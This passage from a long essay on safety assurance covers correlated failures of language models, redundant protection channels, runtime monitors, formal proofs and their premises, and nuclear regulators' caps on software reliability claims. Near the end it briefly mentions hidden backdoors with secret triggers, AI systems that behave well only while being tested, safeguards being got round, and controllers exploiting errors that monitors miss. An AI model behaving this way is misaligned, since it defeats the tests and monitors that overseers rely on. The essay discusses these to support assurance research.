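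Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that large language models have revived the idea of building many versions because they write programs so cheaply. They also provide plenty of data on how learned models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If accuracy and agreement rise together, improving each member of an ensemble will reduce both the errors and the benefit of having several members.

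In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs were 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models cuts the variance of the error by only about 15%, rather than the two thirds it would if their errors were independent. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would be only as good as averaging 1.3 independent ones.

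A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If the models had erred independently, and each had been right only half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on about 0.003% of questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

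That last figure matters for safety because an engineer could treat disagreement between two models as an alarm, which would miss any question on which both make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure of this danger. It considers the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

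These results concern language models answering questions, at error rates far above one in a million, so the correlations can't be applied directly to a reactor model. Their likely causes would still be present, though. Two learned models of the same cooling circuit would train on the same plant records, so an event missing from the records would be missing from both models.

### A second channel that may be perfect

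Independence is easier to defend when the engineers make a different kind of claim about the second system. Littlewood and Rushby consider a protection system like the one at Sizewell B, where either of two channels can shut the plant down. For the complex channel A, the assessor claims a failure probability $p_A$ per demand. For the simple channel B, the assessor claims a probability $p_B$ that it is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

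$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails} \mid B \text{ imperfect})\;P(B \text{ imperfect}) = p_A\,p_B$$

If $p_A$ is one in 10,000 and $p_B$ is one in 100, the bound is one in a million. Supporting that value of $p_A$ takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, the size of the test at Sizewell B.

The last step works because imperfection is a property of channel B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once the assessor knows $p_A$, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Difficult demands that would defeat both channels do not invalidate the bound, because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If the assessor had only a failure rate for each channel, they would also need the covariance.

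The assessor is uncertain about both $p_A$ and $p_B$, however, and the two uncertainties may be correlated. If both teams worked from the same mistaken analysis of the plant's hazards, A would fail more often than the tests suggested and B would probably be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by assigning a probability $C$ to a common fault that makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes roughly $C + p_A\,p_B$. In their worked example $C$ is $10^{-5}$, $p_A$ is $10^{-3}$ and $p_B$ is $10^{-2}$, which gives $2\times10^{-5}$, half of it from $C$. With the same $C$ and the better figure of one in 10,000 for $p_A$, the bound is 11 in a million, compared with one in a million without $C$.

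They think $C$ could plausibly be as low as $10^{-7}$ if it covered only common faults. They use $10^{-5}$ because $C$ also has to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs, and because British nuclear guidance recommends that figure as the limit for claims about common faults. They admit that nobody has experience of assigning probabilities of imperfection, though they find values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible.

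Another method avoids $C$ by working with confidence levels. If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, the assessor can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The method multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts. On the pessimistic reading that Bishop and colleagues gave to such doubts, the resulting 15% doubt would far outweigh the tiny failure rate.

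Later papers relax other parts of the argument. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, allow channel B to be only "quasi-perfect". *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how an assessor can update a cautious estimate after the two-channel system has handled demands without failing.

Burns and Littlewood apply the bound to systems that run continuously, using a failure rate instead of a failure probability. Their channel A runs the full software and might miss one deadline in 1,000 hours. Channel B runs only the critical parts, and its designers calculate in advance the longest time each part can take. If there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system misses a deadline at most once in 100,000 hours. They argue that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels can be independent, because measurement supports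 the claim about A and mathematical analysis supports the claim about B. The argument covers only timing and assumes the deadlines are correct. If a deadline were too long for safe flight, both channels could meet it and the flight could still be unsafe.

At the reactor, channel A could be the controller that the engineers verified against the cooling model. Channel B could be a hard-wired system that drops the control rods when the coolant passes a fixed temperature. B also relies on a small world model, in which the thermometer reads correctly, the rods fall within a few seconds, and the fuel then stays below its limit. The 1% is the engineers' credence that this model is inadequate, and they can defend that figure with the same kinds of argument as any claim of perfection. Three weeks of error-free running support a bound of one error in 10,000 minutes for the cooling model. Multiplying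 this by the 1% for channel B gives a bound of one harmful failure in a million minutes.

The risk over a year is lower than that rate suggests, because harm requires B to be imperfect, and the chance of that stays at 1%. The rate alone would allow a 41% chance of harm. With a 1% doubt about B, a yearly risk of one in a million would still require the chance of an error in the cooling model during the year to be at most one in 10,000, and it takes 30,000 error-free years to show that.

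### Alarms for a failing model

A monitor checks during operation whether the world model still fits, and hands control to a fallback when it does not. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous car, the monitor checks whether the model's assumptions about roads, weather and other road users still hold, and switches to a backup system if they are about to fail. The backup system has fewer safety rules to satisfy and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

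The monitor does not make the model any better. It changes which model errors lead to harm:

$$\text{rate of harm} \le \text{rate of model errors} \times P(\text{no safe response in time} \mid \text{model error})$$

The bound covers harm that requires a model error. A monitor that catches 99% of errors in time makes the bound a hundred times smaller, as does a second channel with a 1% chance of being imperfect.

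The cooling model suits this arrangement because it predicts ranges. Any reading outside the predicted range is a model error, so the monitor detects the error as soon as it takes the reading. A model that gives probabilities is hard to monitor and to test because no single reading contradicts it. A monitor also detects only what the sensors measure, so it would miss a crack growing inside a pipe until the pipe breaks.

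Suppose the fuel normally runs 60 degrees below its limit, the monitor takes a reading once a minute, and the shutdown takes ten seconds. A fault could then heat the fuel for up to 70 seconds, so the fuel stays below its limit only if the fault adds less than about 51 degrees a minute. A stuck valve that adds ten degrees a minute is harmless, but a broken pipe that adds 120 could push the fuel past the limit in 30 seconds, before the next reading. More frequent readings help, but the engineers still need to know how fast the worst fault can heat the fuel.

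Engineers can test the monitor by staging faults. If it catches all of about 300 staged faults in time, they can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of faults like those. At one model error per 10,000 minutes, waiting for 300 natural errors would take 5.7 years. But the 1% limit applies only to the kinds of fault the engineers thought to stage.

False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. If readings are normally distributed, a range of five standard deviations on either side of the mean gives one false alarm per instrument about every three years, or about 30 a year across 100 instruments. At four standard deviations, each instrument alone would give about 33 a year, and operators who get that many tend to stop believing them. Littlewood and Rushby find that, for missed alarms, even a modest claim about the monitor, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is imperfect,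 greatly reduces the risk. For false alarms, the claim may need to be as strong as one in a million, unless the fallback does little harm when triggered unnecessarily.

Littlewood and Rushby analyse two incidents that show how a monitor can fail along with the system it checks. In the first, in February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. Both had known faults, and the fault in the chosen computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and gave a warning, but the warning system ignored that device unless both computers had failed. The designers had used the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer both to choose the computer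 and to decide when to use the monitor's warning.

In May 1997 the monitor itself contained a bad model of the world. American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. Its monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, because the designers had assumed that no aircraft would roll that fast. When the plane exceeded that rate, the monitor registered a failed data connection and reset it, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The software worked as designed, so proving it correct would not have helped. The designers' assumption held on ordinary flights but failed in an emergency, when the pilots most needed the displays.

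Shared sensors are a simpler common cause. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which faulty software for cleaning up sensor data had no diverse backup. At the reactor, a thermometer that reads 40 degrees too low would give the cooling model, the controller and the monitor the same wrong temperature. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for monitored systems therefore has a separate term for the failure rate of shared parts, which improving the monitor does not reduce. They recommend that a monitor check something taken directly from the safety case and different in kind from what the main system computes. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether the fuel was sensibly distributed between the tanks, and it would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

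Searching for better controllers can weaken a monitor in the same way it weakens a model. If a developer discards every controller that triggers the monitor's alarm, any remaining controller that exploits a model error exploits one the monitor misses.

A fallback also has to be safe in the situation the model got wrong. Reactors can shut down, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that brakes to a halt whenever it meets something unfamiliar may cause a crash on a motorway.

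### Covering a region with tests

Knowing how fast the fuel can heat up made it possible to identify which faults the monitor would catch in time. A similar limit can let a few tests cover a range of operating conditions.

Suppose two settings, pump speed and valve position, determine the conditions in the cooling circuit. The engineers divide each setting's range into ten equal parts and test the centre of each of the 100 squares, recording the gap between the predicted and actual temperature. Within a square, each setting is at most a twentieth of its range from its value at the centre. If the gap changes by at most $L = 200$ degrees for a full-range change in the settings, and proportionally less for smaller changes, it can change by at most $200 \times 0.05 = 10$ degrees between the centre of a square and any other point in it. If every test finds a gap below five degrees, the gap is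 below 15 everywhere, so a model that allows 15 degrees on either side of its prediction is adequate throughout the region.

This result is much stronger than 100 random observations could give. After 100 tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows an error rate of up to 3%, and it holds only for the mix of conditions that the tests sampled. The covering argument rules out all errors, whichever conditions arise in use and however a planner searches among them.

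It becomes expensive as the number of settings grows, because the number of tests is ten multiplied by itself once for each setting.

| Settings or conditions that vary | Tests with ten points a side | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1.7 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 6 | 1 million | 1.9 years |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1.9 million years |

Finer grids are worse. With 12 conditions, halving the distance between points multiplies the number of tests by 4,096.

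Large numbers of checks are more practical inside a computer, where a verifier that checks a million points a second gets through a trillion in under 12 days. On Dalrymple and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, level 8 requires a formula for how much of the state space the checks have covered after a given time. Covering arguments can therefore help show that a controller is safe in the world model, but engineers have to test the plant itself to show that the model matches it.

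They also have to justify $L$, and they cannot do that from tests alone. Suppose the model is badly wrong in one square of conditions whose sides are a thousandth of the range. That square takes up a millionth of the region and fits between the grid points, so all 100 tests would pass and the measured gaps would vary smoothly. Random tests would land in the square about once in a million tries, so ruling it out by testing takes 3.0 million tests. A limit on $L$ based only on observed smoothness therefore adds no information beyond the observations themselves.

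Physics can supply a better reason. A tonne of water that receives one megawatt of heat warms by about 14 degrees a minute and cannot warm faster, whatever the controller does. This limit follows from a law tested in many other systems, but it holds only if the full tonne of water is there. If half has leaked away, the rest warms by about 29 degrees a minute.

Some changes in a plant are abrupt, such as water boiling, a pump tripping or a valve sticking, and no finite $L$ holds across them. The engineers can treat each combination of these states as a separate region with its own grid. But twenty valves that may each be working or stuck give 1,048,576 combinations, so the number of tests again becomes very large unless the engineers can show that most combinations are impossible or harmless.

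A more promising approach is to assume that the conditions interact only in pairs. Twelve conditions form 66 pairs, so 100 tests for each pair make 6,600 tests instead of a trillion. At one test a minute, the engineers could finish in under five days. But they would miss an error that occurs only when the river is warm, the pump is worn and a valve is half closed.

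## What proofs remove and what they leave to be observed

A proof can cover every combination of conditions, including the warm river, the worn pump and the half-closed valve all at once, without anyone testing them. Suppose the cooling circuit always holds at least a tonne of water and never receives more than one megawatt of heat, so it warms by at most 14.3 degrees a minute. A thermometer accurate to within two degrees takes a reading every minute, and the shutdown system stops the warming within ten seconds of a signal from the controller. If the controller sends the signal whenever a reading reaches 300 degrees, the water can never get hotter than 319 degrees. In the worst case, the water is at 302 degrees when the thermometer shows just under 300. It then warms by 14.3 degrees before the next reading and by another 2.4 before the shutdown takes effect.

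This holds for every pump speed, valve position and river temperature, because the argument doesn't depend on them. It also holds for every controller that provably sends the signal, including one that searches for unusual plans. If engineers relied on an error-free record instead, they would need a new one for each new controller. The proof lets them reuse their evidence for the premises, as long as the new controller doesn't make the premises less likely to hold, for example by wearing out the shutdown system.

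The proof removes the need to sample what happens inside the model. The engineers still need evidence for the model's assumptions, such as that the circuit holds a tonne of water and that the thermometer is accurate. If half the water leaks away, the temperature could reach 335 degrees even though every step of the proof is valid.

### Wrong proofs and wrong descriptions

Littlewood and Strigini see two problems with relying on proofs for very high reliability. First, the proof may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it. An assessor could in principle give this a probability, but they think it would be hard to estimate. Second, an assessor who knows that a proof is faulty still doesn't know how often the system fails, which could be very often or almost never. A cautious assessor therefore has to add the whole probability of a faulty proof to the risk, and can support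 a one-in-a-million claim only if that probability is at most one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make faulty proofs much rarer. But a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and they thought the description might still not match the real thing. For example, a search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that appears only when the list is very long, and Ord and colleagues mention that nobody found it for nine years. The routine adds two positions in the list, and their sum can be too large for the computer's fixed-size integers. A proof that treated integers as unlimited would not have revealed the bug.

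Engineers who work with steel or concrete build in margins, for example by designing a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software seldom has an equivalent, because there is often no clear measure of stress on which to base a margin. A cooling circuit does have such a measure, its temperature. If the pipes can withstand 340 degrees, the plant survives the loss of half its water, even though one of the proof's premises has failed. But margins only cover errors up to a certain size, so engineers still need evidence about how large the errors can get.

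### How likely the assumptions are to hold

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, explains assumption coverage, a measure he introduced in 1992. Assumption coverage is the probability that an assumption $X$ holds in the real system. Without evidence about what happens when $X$ fails, even a perfect proof that assumes $X$ supports a probability of safety no higher than $P(X)$.

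Assumptions that allow more kinds of failure are more likely to hold, but they usually make a system more expensive. Powell's example is a group of computers that back each other up. If the designers assume that a faulty computer simply stops, they need two computers to survive one failure and three to survive two. If they assume that it might do anything, including sending different false messages to the others, they need four computers to survive one failure and seven to survive two. The table gives the calculated probability that the system fails during a ten-hour mission if each computer fails independently about once in five years.

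| Design | Computers | If 99% of failures are simple stops | If 99.9999% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 1 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Survives one simple stop | 2 | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ | $5.3\times10^{-8}$ |
| Survives two simple stops | 3 | $6.9\times10^{-6}$ | $7.0\times10^{-10}$ |
| Survives one failure of any kind | 4 | $3.1\times10^{-7}$ | $3.1\times10^{-7}$ |
| Survives two failures of any kind | 7 | $4.2\times10^{-10}$ | $4.2\times10^{-10}$ |

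At 99% coverage, meaning that 99% of computer failures are simple stops, adding a third computer makes the system less reliable because one more computer could fail in some other way. At 99.9999% coverage, three computers do almost as well as seven. But showing 99.9999% coverage with 95% confidence takes 3.0 million observed failures, all of them simple stops. At one failure per computer every five years, that would take 15 million computer-years, so the designers may find it easier to buy four more computers.

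The same proof can give much stronger assurance in one installation than in another, because its assumptions may be more likely to hold there. Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, studied a fault-tolerant aerospace system whose proofs assume a maximum number of faults. They modelled 12,600 configurations and calculated the chance that this assumption would fail during a one-hour mission. It ranged from less than one in 100 billion to more than one in a thousand. These probabilities can't be derived from the proofs alone, and they rest on further assumptions because the fault rates were modelled.

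Kopetz (2004) recommends that designers also prepare a "never-give-up" strategy in case their assumptions about faults are false. At the reactor, this could be a separate cooling system that operators can start by hand.

### A budget for twenty premises

The temperature proof has a handful of premises. A more realistic model of the cooling circuit might have 20, covering instruments, valves, materials and the water supply. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails in a given minute is at most the sum of their separate chances. If the engineers divide a total of one in a million equally, each premise can have a failure chance of at most $5\times10^{-8}$, and supporting that figure at 95% confidence takes about 60 million error-free observations.

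| How the engineers support one in a million per minute | Error-free observations | Time at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole model | 3.0 million | 5.7 years |
| Hold each premise to its share, at 95% confidence for each | 60 million per premise | 114 years |
| Hold each premise to its share, at 95% confidence for all 20 together | 120 million per premise | 228 years |
| Assess the 20 records together | 3.0 million per premise | 5.7 years |

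The third row is longer because 20 separate doubts of 5% could add up to 100%, so each doubt has to shrink to 0.25%. The last row is much shorter because of how the probabilities combine. If premise $i$ fails with probability $\varepsilon_i$ and each premise has an independent record of $n$ observations, the chance that all 20 records are clean is about

$$e^{-n(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_{20})}$$

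This depends only on the sum, so an assessor who sees all the records can bound the sum directly. The larger figures apply when each premise must meet its own limit, as when each supplier certifies its own component.

Dividing the claim into premises saves no time at a single plant, but it allows evidence for many premises to come from other plants. If 1,000 plants use the same type of thermometer and compare it once a minute with a second instrument, they collect 60 million readings in 42 days. Their controllers and pipes can differ, as long as the conditions for the thermometer are similar enough. For some parts, observation could support even the claim of one in a million per year. If the premises are assessed together, each would need 3.0 million error-free years, which a million copies of a component could supply in three years, while a special valve with 1,000 copies in service would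 need 3,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini say pooling can go wrong in two ways. The sample may not reflect the population it came from, or the new item may not belong to that population. For example, a thermometer from a new factory may look identical to the others but contain a different alloy. They also mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Copies of one design share its faults, so a condition new to all of them can disable many at once.

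Some premises, such as one about the diameter of a particular pipe at this plant, have no population to sample. Each is true or false from the start, so the engineers need a good measurement instead of a long record. Suppose contractors install the wrong pipe once in 1,000 times and an inspector misses the mistake once in 1,000 times. The chance that a wrong pipe is installed and stays in place is then one in a million, which is 20 times the pipe premise's share of the budget.

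### Where verified software has failed

Software with machine-checked proofs has existed long enough for people to look for its failures. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Each system is meant to keep data consistent across several computers even if messages go astray, and IronFleet and Verdi are also meant to do so if a computer crashes.

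| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that it would always receive a request in one piece |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, IronFleet's tools reported that the proof had succeeded |
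| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically searched for errors in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They found none, whereas well-established unverified systems have many, so the proofs had worked. Most of the bugs they did find came from false assumptions in the proofs. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from everyone using the server that missed it.

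To show what was missing from IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer ignored repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never required the program to ignore repeated requests. Both could reasonably claim to be right, which is a difficulty with any specification that people read differently.

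These were research prototypes, and a count of bugs does not give a failure rate. Still, all three systems had at least one problem outside the verified code, so it would be hard to claim that a new system of this kind has only a one-in-a-million chance of a false premise. The faulty parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, though, and Fonseca and colleagues built tests for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in the code linking it to the network and disk.

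CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor, has a stronger record. According to CompCert's own description, the proof shows that the translated code behaves exactly as the formal meaning of the source program requires. Csmith's developers tested this claim with their tool, which generates random C programs. They compared the results of 11 compilers and reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that the proof did not yet cover. Two more came from the formal description of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. The next program in the chain rejected the faulty code, so it did no harm.

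CompCert was the only compiler in the comparison with no errors in the stages that improve the code. After its main developer extended the proof to more of the compiler, about six processor-years of testing found no wrong code in the next version. A later test ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.1 without an error, which by itself supports an upper bound of three errors per million such programs at 95% confidence. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, also passed, but only with their optimisations switched off. The test therefore gives no reason to trust CompCert more than those two in their simplest settings, so any extra confidence has to come from the proof.

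Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, identify places where CompCert could still go wrong, including the formal models of C and of the processors, and some of the techniques CompCert uses to call external algorithms.

Proofs about software, including those for seL4, also assume that the hardware works. seL4 is a verified operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and devices. If the processor does something that its formal description rules out, the proof no longer applies. Ord and colleagues cite one such fault, an arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium processor, discovered in the 1990s, that affected between three and five million chips. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* describes a version of CompCert that relaxes the hardware assumption a little by adding protections against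 hardware faults to the compiled code. For example, it duplicates reads from memory in case a fault has altered the data. Its guarantee can then hold despite certain faults, but its designers have to specify which ones.

### Models that follow from physical law

At level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, developers prove that a world model permits everything that physical law permits. Some of the model's premises are then laws such as the conservation of energy, which are far better tested than any thermometer. Such a law is supposed to hold everywhere, so every engine, power station and laboratory experiment tests it. It also doesn't depend on which controller runs the plant. Physicists also know roughly where the familiar laws stop working. Newtonian mechanics fails inside atoms and near the speed of light, and the flow of water in a cooling pipe is far from both conditions.

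Such a proof would protect against a common type of mistake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT and got 15 million. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the relevant theory but left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. An attempt to prove that their model permitted everything the theory permitted would have failed because of this omission, provided that the theory was complete and the nuclear data were right.

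A proof wouldn't have helped Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's temperature and the laws of heat conduction to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, when the true figure is about 4.5 billion. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth, which nobody had yet discovered. Such a gap seems much less likely today for ordinary water and steel than it was for the interior of a planet in the nineteenth century, though it is hard to say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

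For a reactor, the physical laws are the safest premises. They determine how the plant changes from a given starting state, but engineers have to measure that state. A law about heat flow is no evidence that a tank is full or a weld has no crack. The properties of a particular steel follow from physical law in principle, but in practice engineers measure samples and hope the rest is similar. Corrosion and radiation then change the steel over the years.

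People are the hardest part to model. No law limits what a tired operator might do, or which valve a contractor might fit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can allow for many human actions without giving them probabilities, but each action added makes it harder to prove that the plant is safe. They also require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The proof therefore assumes that the modeller left out no such effect, and there is no obvious way to sample the effects that a modeller forgot.

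### Risks smaller than the chance of a mistake

A premise that nobody has noticed gets no share of the budget. It is a hidden flaw, and Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of such flaws can outweigh a very small risk estimate. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could turn ordinary matter into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. An influential 1999 analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous one below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, or 1.5 million times the calculated risk.

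In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case under which the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected risk estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, even lower than the original, so the conclusion still held. How much a flaw matters depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument fails.

Nobody has a good figure for the probability of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where critics worried mostly about black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published one, but one of them mentioned a figure below $10^{-40}$ at a conference. Ord and colleagues work backwards from a risk that might be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of at most 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a serious flaw in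 the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They consider one in 10,000 generous, and think it would be overly bold to assume 0.15% without a substantial argument.

A physicist could object that black holes that swallow planets are far-fetched, so the probability of disaster should be tiny even if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept a similar point about dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. It is debatable how closely a collider resembles the pencil. A reactor clearly doesn't, because engineers know several ways its fuel can melt. If its safety argument has a flaw, the chance of harm could be substantial.

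They also consider the objection that their own argument might be flawed. If there were a 90% chance that it is flawed and that people should accept the published figure, a published risk of one in a billion that their method raises to one in a million would still come to about one in ten million.

A hidden flaw in one argument is less dangerous when other, separate arguments support the same conclusion. The 2008 safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that they would evaporate, then that any stable ones would be unlikely to keep their electric charge. Finally, it used the survival of very dense stars to argue that any stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the arguments share assumptions, as it does for redundant programs.

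### Cosmic rays as a test record

Some of the evidence about collider safety comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have constantly struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. Many of them have more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, we might expect to see some damage.

This is a zero-failure test with a very large record. If $n$ comparable collisions have occurred in nature without a disaster and a collider will produce $m$, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the collider causes one is about $3m/n$. A one-in-a-million bound therefore requires three million natural collisions for each artificial one. Engineers could not wait for a record that large, but it may already exist in nature.

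The cosmic-ray collisions have to resemble collider collisions in the ways that affect the risk. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be nearly at rest. The 1999 analysis therefore used collisions between cosmic rays in open space. It estimated how many strangelets they would produce, how much magnetic fields would slow them, and how many would end up in new stars, where they would cause visible explosions. This made the comparison fairer but added most of the 30 steps. The 2008 study used white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole.

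The record also has to be one that could have turned out differently. Tegmark and Bostrom objected that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so observers will find their own planet intact however dangerous the collisions are. In a classical test, a dangerous world would pass with probability one, so passing supports no confidence. They avoided this problem by looking at when planets form. If disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their result depends on that reasoning and on a model of how fast planets formed.

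Countless observations support the conservation of energy, but there is no such record for the reactor as a whole, because this cooling circuit has never run under this controller.

### The dispute over guarantees for AI

Since 2024, the argument over formal guarantees for AI in the physical world has largely been about whether anyone can support their premises. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be as safety-critical as aircraft, and that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in them. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Someone could also plant a behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a secret trigger and is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. A system that could recognise tests might behave well only during them. A proof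 that covers every input would rule out all of these failures, if one were available.

They also point to the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This improvement of at least sixtyfold is a good argument for theory. But 0.4% per decade is about four in 10,000 per year, or 400 times the one-in-a-million figure, and bridges are much simpler than most of the settings where people would use AI.

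Sceptics generally accept the logic of such proofs but think the premises become doubtful once a system deals with people, living things or a large part of the economy. Suppose an AI system answers questions from the public, and its world model lists what a reader might do with an answer. If the list includes every foolish or malicious action, hardly any answer is provably safe, but if it leaves some out, someone has to show that readers almost never take them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that concepts like harm and causation are hard to define formally, so the specification has similar problems.

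Where a proof isn't feasible, their proposal allows a weaker guarantee, an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm that becomes more reliable with more computing power. This makes the approach usable in more settings, but extra computing power only improves the calculation within the model and provides no evidence that the model matches the world.

Supporters of proofs can fairly reply that testing has premises too. A tester assumes that use will resemble the test, often without stating how. A proof requires its authors to write their premises down, so critics can dispute them and engineers can monitor whether they hold. For a braking system on a dry road, a guarantee that depends on little more than Newtonian physics may be very good. The premises for a general-purpose assistant are harder to list.

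An AI system might also interfere with the things the premises describe. Dalrymple and colleagues reject purely empirical evaluation partly because an adversary may find inputs that the testers missed. Pooled records of sensors and valves have the same weakness. A thermometer's 60 million clean readings come from plants where nothing was trying to fool it, so they show little about how it would perform under a controller that could gain from a false reading. The engineers could try to prove that the controller cannot affect the thermometer, but the proof would need new premises about the wiring, the heat near the sensor and the people who maintain it.

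## What engineers and AI safety programmes claim when the figure cannot be shown

The engineers cannot show that the cooling model is wrong less than once in a million years, but the plant's owner still has to decide whether to switch the controller on. Regulators and manufacturers have faced the same decision about safety software for decades. Some limit the reliability anyone may claim, and some require good practice without asking for a figure. Others gather evidence while the software is in use, or state a figure with the conditions it depends on.

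### A cap on what software can contribute

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), caps the reliability that developers can claim for a single computer-based safety system. According to its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the best that anyone can justifiably claim is one failure in 10,000 demands, though ONR would consider a stronger claim if software engineering improved enough to support it. Developers should have a robust justification for any claim better than about three failures in ten demands, and how much better the claim can be depends on how important the safety function is.

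| Class of system | Claim ONR accepts initially | Strongest claim with further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR wants 95 to 99% confidence in these figures, but accepts a best estimate at 50% confidence for calculations of the whole plant's risk. At 50%, a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes only about 7,000 tests without a failure, compared with 46,000 at 99%, so the same figure can rest on very different amounts of evidence. A system that fails at exactly that rate would pass the shorter test half the time. Besides the tests, the developer must show excellent practice at every stage of production, and an independent team must examine the finished system.

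Designers then have to get the rest of the protection from other equipment. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. If software can contribute only one in 10,000, the other equipment has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. When designers protect the most important functions with several different systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects at least one other not to use one. Nuclear regulators also do not let designers combine several weak claims into a strong one. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven organisations from nine countries, does not allow four systems that each fail once in ten demands to replace one that fails once in 10,000.

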